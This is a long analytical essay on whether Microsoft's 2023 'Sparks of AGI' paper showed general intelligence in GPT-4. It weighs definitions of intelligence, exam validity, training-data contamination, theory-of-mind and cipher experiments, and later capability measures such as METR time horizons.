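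A defender of the Microsoft team could reply that using the statement's definition doesn't require accepting the rest of it. The definition doesn't mention race, so someone can accept it and still believe that IQ tests are biased and that unequal schooling explains the gaps in scores. Gignac and Szodorai quote it without the claims about race, and name several experts who have since recognized it. AI researchers also knew of the editorial long before 2023, since *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, lists it in its references.

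This reply works for the definition alone, but less well for the statement's second point, that "intelligence tests measure it well". The claims about race depend on that point, because a group's average score shows nothing about its intelligence unless the test measures intelligence. The Microsoft team didn't give GPT-4 an IQ test, so they could leave out the second point as well. But they then needed their own reason to believe that drawing a unicorn or stacking eggs measured what the definition described. There was none in the statement, which was about tests that psychologists had developed for people.

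The reply also doesn't excuse how the paper introduced the definition. A reader who saw only "52 psychologists" and "the science of intelligence" would have taken it for the settled view of a profession, when it came from one side of a bitter public argument. The authors could have explained this in a sentence, or opened with the definition that Legg and Hutter had distilled from about 70 others, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Bender read out the wording that was online in early April 2023, and the authors may have changed it later.

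### What a bar exam shows about a language model

Bender used the bar exam as an example in her complaint about construct validity, which is how well a test measures what people use it to measure. Her complaint would apply even if the definition had come from somewhere else.

Examiners use the bar exam, a short sample of questions, to judge whether a person is ready to practise law. This works, to the extent that it does, because certain abilities tend to go together in people. Someone who can answer hard questions about contracts has usually studied law for years. They can probably also read a client's letter, notice that something is missing from it, and remember next week what the client told them. The examiners can take some of these abilities for granted, so the exam doesn't test them all. Bubeck had made the same point about job interviews for programmers.

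Suppose that 90% of the candidates who would make competent lawyers pass the exam, along with 20% of those who wouldn't. A pass is then 4.5 times as likely from a competent candidate as from an incompetent one. If we thought at first that a candidate had an even chance of being competent, a pass should raise our estimate to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 82%.

We don't know the equivalent of the 20% for GPT-4. A language model might learn to answer exam questions from the enormous amount of legal text online without acquiring the other abilities a lawyer needs. If 90% of the models that couldn't practise law would pass anyway, a pass isn't evidence of competence, and our estimate should stay at 50%.

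The sommelier test is an even clearer case. BigDATAwire included it, with the bar exam and the LSAT (the admission test for American law schools), among the exams on which GPT-4 excelled. It tests wine theory, and a person who passes it has almost certainly tasted a lot of wine, but GPT-4 had never tasted any. Its score shows that it could answer questions about wine, which may help someone choose a bottle, but we can't infer from it the other things we would infer about a person.

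Bender objects to inferring general intelligence from good answers, as the Sparks paper does many times. She doesn't dispute the scores. GPT-4 really could answer most of the questions on the bar exam, each of which is a small legal problem. But the inference is disputed even for people. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, recall the psychologist Edwin Boring's 1923 complaint that intelligence is "what the tests test". Bender thinks IQ tests largely measure how comfortable someone is with the way white middle-class families talk. Psychologists can at least compare people's scores with how they later do at school and at work, and argue about what the results mean.

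Researchers could similarly give the bar exam to 30 language models, ask each to draft contracts and advise imaginary clients, and have lawyers grade the work without knowing which model produced it. If the models with higher exam scores also did better legal work, the exam would have some validity for models. The Microsoft team did no such study, though it would have been hard to do well in March 2023, when few other models were as capable as GPT-4.

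In her 2026 encyclopedia article, Bender asks for more than that. She argues that companies infer "capabilities" from a limited set of test questions, and that these claims remain unsupported until someone has a theory of how the system produces the right answers. This seems too strict. We can tell that children reason even though we have no complete theory of how their brains do it. Her demand makes more sense as a warning about unfamiliar systems, because we can't assume, as we can with other people, that GPT-4 works roughly like our own minds.

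Gignac and Szodorai take the middle position. They think machines could have intelligence, but that a proper test of it must use tasks that are new to the system, be given to everyone under the same conditions, and have agreed right answers. The Microsoft team tried hard to meet the first requirement. They largely gave up on the other two by choosing free conversation and judging the answers themselves, although their arithmetic problems had right answers. Gignac and Szodorai conclude that AI systems have mostly shown "artificial achievement", meaning success at things they have trained for, and that there is far less evidence of artificial intelligence.

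### Looking for a general factor in machines

Psychologists who believe in general intelligence have a statistical argument for it. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. A single hidden factor, which Charles Spearman called *g*, could explain this. In the simplest version, each test has a "loading", a number that shows how strongly its scores depend on *g*, and the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings:

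r₁₂ = λ₁ × λ₂.

If a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8 and a puzzle test a loading of 0.7, their scores should correlate at 0.56. When one set of loadings roughly predicts the correlations between all the tests, a psychologist can summarize the results with a single factor.

Some researchers have applied this method to AI by treating each model as a test-taker. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models* argues that, by modelling AGI on human general intelligence, researchers could measure how much general intelligence different systems have. Such a measure would be more precise than "sparks" and would show how far GPT-4 was ahead of GPT-3.5.

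Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that the statistics can't identify the cause. A common factor would produce correlations like these, but so could other things. For instance, larger models with more training data tend to do better at most tasks. Scores on law and chemistry could rise together across a group of models because the larger ones were trained on more text about both subjects, even if no single ability were at work. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models* itself uses the term "artificial general ability" rather than "artificial general intelligence" because of the doubts that Gignac and Szodorai had raised.

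### How the verdict on GPT-4 depends on the definition

According to Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2023), *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* acknowledges in its introduction that GPT-4 failed one common definition of AGI because it didn't come close to being able to do everything a human can do. The paper also says that GPT-4 had no inner motivation or goals, which some other definitions require. The claim in its title therefore depends on the looser definition from 1994.

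OpenAI's charter, like its contract with Microsoft, defines AGI by economically valuable work. GPT-4 was nowhere near that standard either, though for different reasons. A machine that could do most paid jobs would meet the charter's definition even if it were useless at caring for a sick relative, which people often do without pay. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that this treats other kinds of work as less valuable.

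A third definition makes most of GPT-4's exam results irrelevant. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet distinguishes having a skill from being able to acquire new ones. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how different the new tasks are from the old ones. If two people play chess equally well, but one has played 50 games and the other 50,000, Chollet's definition suggests that the first is more intelligent, though a test of their current skill would give them the same score.

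By Chollet's definition, GPT-4's bar exam score means little unless we know how much legal text it trained on, which OpenAI kept secret. It trained on far more text overall than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it probably learned inefficiently. The Microsoft team's experiment with made-up commands is better evidence in its favour, because GPT-4 learned to use them from a short description, though it retained this only until the session ended.

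Other researchers chose a definition that gave a much more favourable result. Later in 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the best language models had already achieved "the most important parts of AGI", by which they meant following instructions across many subjects, tasks and languages. They acknowledged that the models were bad at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that this treats arithmetic and accuracy as less important, and that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig never explain why. Gary Marcus thinks an AGI must be able to reason logically and do arithmetic.

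In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues explain these disagreements by arguing that intelligence is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and praises, as "healthy" does. To decide what counts as healthy, a doctor needs both facts about bodies and a view of what a body should be able to do. Similarly, anyone who defines AGI must decide which abilities matter, even researchers who want only a neutral common vocabulary. For example, a well-known proposal for ranking systems by "levels of AGI" left out physical tasks without explaining why, although they are no harder to test than mental ones.

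They are right that experiments can't show which of these definitions is right. But once someone has chosen a definition, whether GPT-4 meets it is largely a question of fact. Bender and Bubeck could agree that GPT-4 didn't meet OpenAI's definition and met part of the 1994 one.

The argument over definitions has continued as the systems have improved. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a more recent commentary in Nature, in which Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that "by reasonable standards" artificial systems are now generally intelligent. They say people who disagree are often confused about what general intelligence is, or hold machines to standards that favour humans. Their claim is about systems much more capable than GPT-4, so it doesn't show that the Microsoft team was right in 2023.

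Many of these definitions treat "human-level" as a point on a scale that a machine can approach from below. This assumes that we can rank all intelligences in a single order, an assumption that *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* examines. GPT-4 is hard to place in such a ranking because it did better than most people who take the bar exam and worse than many children at tic-tac-toe. If there is no single scale, the Sparks paper's claim that GPT-4 was "strikingly close to human-level" can be true for some tasks and false for others, but it has no clear meaning for GPT-4 as a whole.

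## Whether the tests showed reasoning or recall

Bubeck and his critics mostly agreed on what GPT-4 had written but disagreed about how it had produced the text. Here, a model reasons if it works from the facts in the question, so that its answer changes correctly when those facts change. It recalls if it reproduces an answer, or the usual form of one, from similar questions in its training text.

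A model that reasons about eggs and laptops should also be able to handle other objects, but one that relies on recall may fail when the objects are unfamiliar. Bubeck himself said on Microsoft Research's podcast that before the unicorn test he kept wondering whether GPT-4 was just matching patterns, because he couldn't see how real intelligence could come from such simple components.

### How contamination imitates reasoning

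Suppose a biology question and its answer appear on a revision website. When the training program reaches that page, it adjusts the model to make the printed answer more probable after the question. If many sites carry the same question, the adjustment is repeated, and the model can later answer correctly without using any biology. It may also give a good explanation, since revision sites usually print one. Lee was struck that GPT-4 kept using the word "because" when it explained its answer to a biology exam question, but answer keys are full of that word too. GPT-4 may well have worked the answer out, but the explanation alone couldn't show that it had.

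One way to check for memorized answers is to compare a model's results on old and new questions, because it can't have memorized questions written after its developers collected the training text. Heaven (2023), in the MIT Technology Review article *Large language models aren't people*, reports that machine-learning engineer Horace He tried this with programming problems from Codeforces. GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 problems posted before 2021, roughly when its training text ended, and 0 out of 10 posted afterwards.

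Luck is a very unlikely explanation. If the two sets were equally hard and GPT-4 was going to solve ten of the twenty problems, the chance that all ten would come from the older set is

1 / C(20, 10) = 1 / 184,756,

where C(20, 10) is the number of ways to choose ten problems out of twenty. The newer problems may have been harder, which would make the split less surprising. But other people also noticed that GPT-4's scores fell on material from after 2021. This weakens Bubeck's evidence that the model was superhuman at coding, since candidates discuss interview questions online and companies tend to ask similar ones.

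OpenAI said it had checked that the exams it gave GPT-4 didn't contain text from the training data. In a study with Microsoft of medical licensing exams, it used questions behind a paywall. Heaven points out that GPT-4 could still have seen similar questions. If the training data includes a case of a 54-year-old with chest pain, a search for matching text will miss an exam question that changes only the patient's age to 61, even though the model could reuse the answer almost unchanged.

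Recognizing familiar cases is not a flaw, since doctors do it too, but it doesn't prove that the model could handle unfamiliar ones. Samuel Bowman, an AI researcher at New York University, told Eisenstein that testers had to be "super-creative" and invent questions unlike anything on the internet, and that even then they should treat the results with caution.

### One riddle in three versions

Researchers can use variations of a riddle to tell recall from reasoning. The original riddle asks which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of bricks, and the answer is that they weigh the same. In a hypothetical test, a researcher asks three models this riddle 100 times each, then asks a reworded version and a version with a different answer. One model has memorized only the original sentence, another has learned the riddle's general pattern, and the third compares the weights.

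| Question | Right answer | Memorized sentence | Learned pattern | Compares weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pound of feathers or a pound of bricks? | The same | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| A kilo of goose down or a kilo of gravel? | The same | 33 | 97 | 97 |
| A pound of feathers or two pounds of bricks? | The bricks | 33 | 3 | 96 |

The model that memorized the sentence can only guess on the other two questions, and with three possible answers (feathers, bricks or the same) it is right about a third of the time. Rewording the riddle exposes only this model, while changing the correct answer also exposes the one that learned the pattern. That model then does much worse than guessing because it keeps answering that the weights are the same.

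A real model may well do both. If it scored 60 on the last question, the researcher would look at the other 40 answers. If nearly all of them were "the same", the model was probably recalling the old riddle. A mixture of errors would suggest that it was comparing the weights but sometimes making mistakes.

The Microsoft team's main precaution against recall was to write questions they thought weren't online. This guards against GPT-4 repeating memorized sentences, but does much less to rule out that it was applying a learned pattern. The useful retests are therefore the ones that changed the right answer or the objects in the question.

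### Stacking a marshmallow

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, wrote her own version of the puzzle about the book, eggs, laptop, bottle and nail. According to Heaven, her objects were a marshmallow, a toothpick, a glass of water and a bowl of pudding. GPT-4 proposed standing the toothpick in the pudding, pushing the marshmallow onto it, and balancing the full glass on top. It added that the stack might not be very stable.

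A person would probably start with one of the two heavy objects and leave the marshmallow and toothpick until last. Bubeck had used ChatGPT's idea of putting eggs on a nail to show how much better GPT-4 was, but GPT-4's plan here is about as bad. The plan is odder still because it came with a sensible warning about spills.

Mitchell's puzzle is harder than the original in one respect, because the original's book and laptop are flat and make obvious layers, while pudding and a glass of water are poor platforms. A single answer also doesn't show how often GPT-4 would fail, just as the Microsoft team's single answer didn't show how often it would succeed. Microsoft could also reply that its early version was stronger. Even so, a model with a general grasp of weight and support shouldn't put a full glass on a marshmallow. GPT-4 may have been following a pattern in ordinary text, where people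 do put marshmallows on sticks and toothpicks in food. It had probably learned more about how people arrange particular things than about why the arrangements stand up.

### The popcorn bag and the cat

Researchers varied the theory of mind tests much more thoroughly. In February 2023, Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported that GPT-3.5 had passed classic tests of false belief at about the level of a nine-year-old. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she would believe the bag was full of chocolate. Another story, about John, Mark and a cat, was almost the same as the one Lee gave GPT-4.

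In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Harvard cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman made small changes to both stories that should have changed the answer. He used Kosinski's set-up, which shows the probability the model gives to each possible next word. On the original stories, GPT-3.5 gave the correct answers, "chocolate" and "basket", probabilities of 99% and 98%. The table shows the probability it gave to the same answers after each change made them wrong.

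| Change to the story | Old answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Chocolate | 95% |
| Sam can't read | Chocolate | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | Chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate | 87% |
| John can see into both of the cat's containers | First container | 94% |
| The cat sits on the basket, then on the box | Basket | 97% |
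| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | Basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Basket | 99% |

When the facts changed, GPT-3.5 gave the old answer with almost the same confidence, much like the hypothetical model that learned the pattern of the riddle. Ullman suggests that GPT-3.5 may have learned from many such stories that a person will look for an object where it isn't, even when that person is Mark, who put it where it is.

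GPT-3.5 did somewhat better when Ullman asked it to complete a sentence about how delighted Sam was to find the bag, because she loved eating what was in it. With the transparent bag, it gave popcorn, the right answer, a probability of 58%. Ullman had reported in an earlier version of the paper that the model got this wrong too. He later traced the difference to an accidental double space in his prompt, which was enough to make chocolate the likelier answer but would be unlikely to sway someone who understood the story.

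Ullman argues that the model's eight failures on odd stories can outweigh its successes on normal ones. Suppose a machine gets 100 easy multiplications such as 3 × 7 right, then completely fails at 213 × 261. Its average score is over 99%, but nobody who knew about the failure would say it had learned to multiply. A method of multiplying should work for large numbers as well as small ones, so the machine has probably memorized the easy answers.

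This is a good argument if the failure is real, but some of the altered stories have less clear answers than 213 × 261. If Sam can't read and can't see into the bag, she has no reason to believe that it contains popcorn, so neither of the obvious completions is right. The story in which Mark phones John still ends by stating that John doesn't know what happened in the room. Ullman argues that even children know the principles behind the changes, but he reports no scores from people on the altered stories. Some adults would probably get a few of them wrong, though few would think that Sam expected chocolate in a see-through bag of popcorn.

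The larger limitation is that Ullman tested GPT-3.5. The Microsoft team's paper came out the following month, and one of Lee's results suggests that GPT-4 was better at these questions. In the story that This American Life describes, both men come back and Lee asks what everyone thinks. This is very close to the last change in the table. GPT-3.5 answered that Mark would expect the cat to be in the basket, while GPT-4 correctly answered that John would expect it in the basket and Mark would expect it in the box. A model that relied only on the usual pattern would have had trouble giving the two men different beliefs.

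Lee's question was a little easier than Ullman's, at least in the programme's account. It left out a confusing sentence saying that neither man knows what happened while he was away, and asking about everyone hinted that the answers might differ. The result is still one of the better pieces of evidence that GPT-4 was keeping track of the people in the story.

Later work on GPT-4 gave mixed results. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the research, describes a 2024 study in which GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks and beat them on tasks about irony and other non-literal language. The survey adds that the tasks came from earlier research and were probably in GPT-4's training data. It also describes tests of second-order belief, which is what one person thinks another person believes. Large models such as GPT-4 passed the original version but sometimes failed when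 the researchers reworded or altered it.

### Why a model might fail the transparent bag

To predict what Sam believes, a model has to infer that she can see through the bag, that she will recognize the popcorn, and that she will trust what she sees over the label. A wrong answer doesn't show which step went wrong.

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, made small changes to the transparent-bag story to test different explanations of the failure. They concluded that models often failed because they missed the commonsense inference that someone who sees a transparent container recognizes what is in it. According to *Understanding Large Language Models*, researchers found in 2025 that models made many fewer errors on Ullman's stories when the text stated such implications explicitly.

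This helps the models' defenders a little. If a model predicts Sam's belief correctly once the story states that she recognizes the popcorn, it can make some use of information about what people know. But it needs help that a young child wouldn't. Bubeck had told the podcast that he couldn't distinguish GPT-4's theory of mind from an adult's, and an adult shouldn't need to be told that Sam can see through a transparent container.

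In April 2023, WIRED asked ChatGPT for ten six-letter words with "k" as the third letter. Only four of its ten words fit, counting the invented word "bekind". When asked which words were wrong, the chatbot listed three of the correct ones, including "inkjet", and missed "market" and "wicket". When WIRED repeated the test with GPT-4, the model often apologized and gave wrong answers to the follow-up question even when its first list was perfect.

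WIRED blamed the way a chatbot writes its answer piece by piece. Another likely cause is that language models receive text in chunks that are often longer than a letter, so they have to recall a word's spelling rather than read it. A person who couldn't see the page would also struggle to find the third letter. The test is good evidence that GPT-4 was unreliable, but poor evidence about whether it could reason.

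### The unicorn's horn and the backwards commands

Bubeck answered the charge of recall with the unicorn edit, in which his team removed the horn from a drawing of a unicorn and turned the animal round, and GPT-4 put the horn back in the right place. Of the paper's famous demonstrations, this one comes closest to changing the right answer, because the correct coordinates for the horn were now different from those in any drawing GPT-4 might have memorized.

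The test would have been stronger if it had also gone against a familiar pattern. Nearly every text about unicorns puts the horn on the head, so GPT-4 only had to find the head. That was easy if a comment in the code labelled it, as comments in people's drawing code often do. A researcher could remove any such comments, move the parts around, and ask for a horn on the left back knee. A model that could read the drawing from its coordinates should do this almost as well, whereas one that relied on the usual layout of animals would tend to put the horn on the head anyway. The edit rules out a memorized picture, but without this further test, GPT-4 may still have relied on a memorized layout.

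In a harder test, the Microsoft team gave GPT-4 commands that worked backwards, and it mostly used them as if they worked normally. This is the error we would expect if GPT-4 was relying on recall. Bubeck's case looks stronger when GPT-4 could combine familiar pieces in a new way than when it had to ignore what it had learned about one of them.

### A missing line of algebra

A similar question lay behind the online argument over a short step in a proof. One reader first called the proof nonsense, then called it only incomplete.

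The proof is about a function g, which turns one positive number into another. GPT-4 has chosen a number y* for which

g(x) + g(y*) ≤ 2xy*,

and is considering the case where g(x) is greater than x². It then asserts that g(y*) must be less than y*², since otherwise the left side would be greater than the right. It doesn't say why. The reader could see that g(y*) would then be at least y*², but not how this led to a contradiction.

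What he needed was the fact that a square is never negative. Since (x − y*)² ≥ 0, multiplying out gives x² + y*² ≥ 2xy*. So if g(y*) were at least y*², then

g(x) + g(y*) > x² + y*² ≥ 2xy*,

which contradicts the way GPT-4 chose y*. The step was therefore correct.

Mathematicians often leave out lines like this, and a reader usually assumes that the author had them in mind. The critic didn't make that assumption about GPT-4, because he thought a model that writes one word at a time does no reasoning beyond what it writes. GPT-4 had named the contradiction that anyone would look for at that point, perhaps because it had some grasp of the algebra, or perhaps because proofs often continue that way. The critic also found its variable names confusing, which added to his suspicion that it had written what a proof ought to look like.

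His assumption about the page is too strong. A neural network does a great deal of calculation before it produces each word, and some of that could amount to a line of algebra. But nobody could see whether it had, and the correct answer wasn't enough to tell. Grading a proof also takes a lot of work. In this case, several readers had to discuss a single step before they agreed that it was right, and the same critic noted that people had marked another language model's faulty proofs as correct.

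### Ciphers and common sums

The best test of GPT-4 on this question was *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), which gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 eleven deliberately simple tasks, such as counting letters, reversing a list of words and decoding ciphers. "Autoregression" means predicting each word from the ones before it, and the title plays on Microsoft's "sparks". The researchers expected a model trained this way to do better when the right answer was a likely piece of text, even on tasks where that shouldn't matter.

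In one cipher, each letter stands for another letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding a message takes the same steps whether it is a sensible sentence or a jumble of words. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the decoded text was a likely sequence of words, and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When it had to reverse a sequence of words, it got 97% right if the answer was a likely sentence and 53% if it wasn't.

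GPT-4 also did better on common tasks than on rare ones. It correctly decoded a sentence in which each letter had been shifted 13 places in the alphabet, a shift over 100 times more common on the internet than one of 12. When the researchers encoded the same sentence with a shift of 12, GPT-4 turned a remark about planning into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It scored 42% on the most common form of Pig Latin, a children's game of rearranging words, and 23% on a rare form.

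When asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, GPT-4 correctly answered 622.4. This calculation converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so the formula appears all over the internet. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, GPT-4 answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. The second calculation is no harder for someone who knows how to multiply, but people rarely have a reason to write it down.

McCoy and colleagues' results count against both simple explanations, that GPT-4 followed a rule and that it recalled memorized answers. A program that followed the rule for reversing words would do as well with nonsense as with sentences, but GPT-4 did better with likely text, so something besides the rule was clearly helping it. But it can't have memorized the reverse of many random jumbles of words, and it still reversed 53% of them correctly. It probably had a rough version of the procedure and, when that failed,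 relied on which words usually come next.

The researchers chose tasks on which they expected GPT-4 to make mistakes, since they couldn't compare error rates if it made none. The low scores therefore don't show how often GPT-4 failed in ordinary use. The researchers also tested a version of the model released after the Sparks paper. The comparisons are more informative than the scores, because the two sets of problems in each comparison were supposed to be equally difficult.

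The Sparks paper's arithmetic test also supports the idea of a partly learned procedure. Each sum had the form A × B + C × D. If each number can be anything from 1 to 200, there are 200⁴, or 1.6 billion, possible sums, and GPT-4 can't have seen more than a small part of them. It got 90% of the ones it tried right when it wrote out the steps. It might have memorized many of the 40,000 products, but it still had to find the right two and add them. On the narrow question of whether GPT-4 could apply a method to new cases, this is probably better evidence than the unicorn drawing.

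### New puzzles in an old format

Some controlled evidence for reasoning came from GPT-3, an even older model. Taylor Webb, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested it on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a common part of IQ tests. Each puzzle is a grid of shapes with one missing, which the test-taker has to supply by working out the rule. Webb and his colleagues converted shape, colour and position into numbers, so GPT-3 was given sequences of digits that he was confident nobody had written before. Heaven reports that GPT-3 beat a group of undergraduates on some of the team's tests of analogy.

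Mitchell called the study by Webb's team well done but had a reservation about its format. People solving the usual puzzle must look at a picture and decide which features matter, but Webb's team had done that for GPT-3 by writing the features as numbers. GPT-4 did worse than people on ConceptARC, Mitchell's own test of analogies.

Webb's team also told GPT-3 a story about a genie who moves jewels from one bottle to another, then asked it how to move gumballs from one bowl to another using a few objects, including a posterboard and a cardboard tube. The story hints at the solution, and Webb said children could easily solve the problem, but GPT-3 mostly proposed elaborate plans that made no mechanical sense.

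The two results make it hard to reach a single verdict on GPT-3's reasoning. Webb thought these models were worst at problems that require understanding the real world, such as basic physics and social situations. Mitchell's marshmallow example and Ullman's transparent bag example fit that view, which also suggests that a model could find rules in new strings of digits while having only a patchy understanding of what happens when someone tips a tube.

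### Gopnik's warning about anthropomorphism

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in the New York Times story about the paper that systems like GPT-4 were powerful, but that it wasn't clear their text came from anything like human reasoning or common sense. She said everyone anthropomorphizes complicated machines, including people who work in the field. She disliked the constant comparison between AI and humans, "like some sort of game show competition".

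Her warning applies well to the Microsoft researchers, who spent months in conversation with GPT-4 and judged many of the answers themselves. But people's tendency to see minds everywhere doesn't show that they are wrong in a particular case. Eldan knew about the danger, set out to catch GPT-4 bluffing, and changed his mind anyway. The warning is a reason to prefer the cipher scores to anyone's impression of a conversation, including a skeptic's.

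Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, similarly told Wired that Microsoft's paper "shows some interesting phenomena and then makes some really over-the-top claims" (*Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage*, 2023). Ringer worried that talk of highly intelligent systems would encourage people to trust them even when they were deeply flawed.

Ullman goes further and argues that behaviour alone can't settle whether a language model has theory of mind. Kosinski had said that either language models had it or the tests psychologists give to children don't measure it. Ullman rejects both options. He writes that we are entitled to ignore "have a nice day" from a recorded message, though it would be rude to ignore the same words from a person, because we know that different processes produced them. In the same way, a test can be good evidence about a child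 but poor evidence about a language model, which has read far more text and probably works differently. He doesn't rule out theory of mind in machines in principle, and expects that people could build it.

This protects psychologists' tests, but if no answer can ever count in a model's favour, the skeptic's view becomes as hard to refute as the Microsoft team's label. Ullman seems to have been aware of this risk. In an interview that August, he said he could more easily imagine changing his mind if someone found a way to discover what the models had actually learned.

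Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Eisenstein that she was already studying how models reached their answers instead of judging the answers alone. One approach, which Bubeck also favoured, was to study small models with hand-picked training data, so that researchers could leave out anything that gave the answers away. Bowman described signs that some models organized information internally, for instance by mapping out the space in which a story takes place. Such a map would help a model keep track of a cat in a room, and finding one would be much better evidence of reasoning than another correct answer about where the cat was.

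Pavlick was also unsure what to call a system that does the right thing 80% of the time and something bizarre the other 20%, but she said she wasn't comfortable describing that as knowing or understanding. Her figures were hypothetical, but they fit GPT-4 fairly well. People make mistakes too, but someone who can explain in verse why there are infinitely many primes doesn't normally make a mistake as basic as putting a glass of water on a marshmallow.

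### Newer models and published puzzles

GPT-3.5 and the GPT-4 of 2023 are old models now, and we can learn little from their scores about what current ones can do. Ullman anticipated this problem when he compared testing language models to the punishment of the Danaids, who in Greek myth had to fill a leaking basin. By the time someone has shown that one system lacks an ability, people are claiming that a new one has it.

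He also saw that publishing the altered stories would spoil his test, because developers could then collect them as training data, and he apologized to future researchers in a footnote. If a 2026 model correctly answers that Sam can see the popcorn, it may have worked this out or learned the answer from his paper and the discussion that followed. *Understanding Large Language Models*, published in July 2026, still describes models that fail when researchers alter familiar stories, but it relies on studies from 2023 to 2025.

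Fresh problems are a better test of newer systems. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* notes that large AI systems have recently earned gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped people solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology. The Olympiad uses new problems each year, so memorized answers can't explain the medals. Familiar patterns may explain some of the success, since decades of earlier problems are online, but human contestants prepare with those too. Recall is even less likely to explain an answer to a long-standing problem, because there was no answer to memorize.

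## Whether GPT-4 was a step toward general intelligence

By late 2026, AI systems could work out the rules of unfamiliar games and finish programming jobs that take a skilled person hours. GPT-4 was far from being able to do either. Its successors are much more general, but that doesn't show that GPT-4 was an early version of AGI.

To decide whether GPT-4 was a step toward general intelligence, we need to know how engineers got from it to later systems, as well as how good those systems are. The history of flight shows why the development in between matters. A hot-air balloon carried people over Paris in 1783, 120 years before the Wright brothers flew an aeroplane. We don't call the balloon an early aeroplane, because it floats, whereas an aeroplane needs wings to stay up. The Wrights' machine managed only 12 seconds on its first flight, but it was an early aeroplane because later designers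 kept and improved its wings and engine.

### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel thought that early optimism about AI rested on a "first-step fallacy", the assumption that a limited early success means that more of the same work will reach the goal. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the idea to criticise AI projects for decades. In his best-known comparison, a monkey climbs a tree and claims to be making progress towards the moon. The monkey does get a few metres closer, and it could report steady progress until it reached the top of the tree and could climb no further.

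Someone accused of this fallacy can answer by explaining why the method should keep working all the way to the goal. An architect can do this for a staircase, since people reach each floor the same way they reached the last. Measuring progress by something that matters for the goal also helps. Height is a poor measure for the monkey because the hard part of reaching the moon is escaping the Earth's gravity.

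In 2023 the Microsoft team could offer only part of such an answer. Bubeck explained why predicting varied text might produce intelligence, but he called his explanation a hypothesis. OpenAI had an accurate curve for how prediction error fell with more computing power, but it wasn't obvious that this error measured the distance to AGI. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, repeats his 2022 argument that getting better at predicting words is not the same as gaining the deep comprehension that AGI would need.

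### How much more later models could do

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon". It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a task can be before the model fails half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes and that of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. A correction by METR that March lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%. Even with the full 20% cut, GPT-5's horizon would be about 49 times as long as GPT-4's.

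METR later estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers figures above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. A long horizon also doesn't mean that a model can work unsupervised, because the horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single index. GPT-4 scored 125.8, GPT-5 scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 167. The scale has no natural zero, so ratios between scores aren't meaningful. Scores rose about 24 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, then 17 points in the next 13 months, so progress had become faster.

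Neither measure shows how much of human intelligence is still missing. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure that directly. It defined AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divided these abilities into ten areas, using a standard psychological theory of human abilities, and gave each area 10% of the total score, with 100% meaning AGI. The co-authors included Marcus, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, so the definition had support from people who had disagreed sharply about GPT-4.

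| Area (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-4's zero for reasoning is the hardest score to reconcile with the Sparks paper. Reasoning includes planning, which the Microsoft team admitted was weak, but also theory of mind, in which Bubeck couldn't distinguish GPT-4 from an adult. GPT-4 earned most of its points for its knowledge and its handling of text and numbers.

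The total depends on weighting the areas equally, which is a choice. A third of GPT-5's gain came from vision and hearing. Someone who thinks a blind and deaf person can be fully intelligent might leave those areas out, along with speed. GPT-4 would then have 24 of the remaining 70 points (34%) and GPT-5 would have 44 (63%). Both scores go up, but GPT-5's is still nearly twice GPT-4's.

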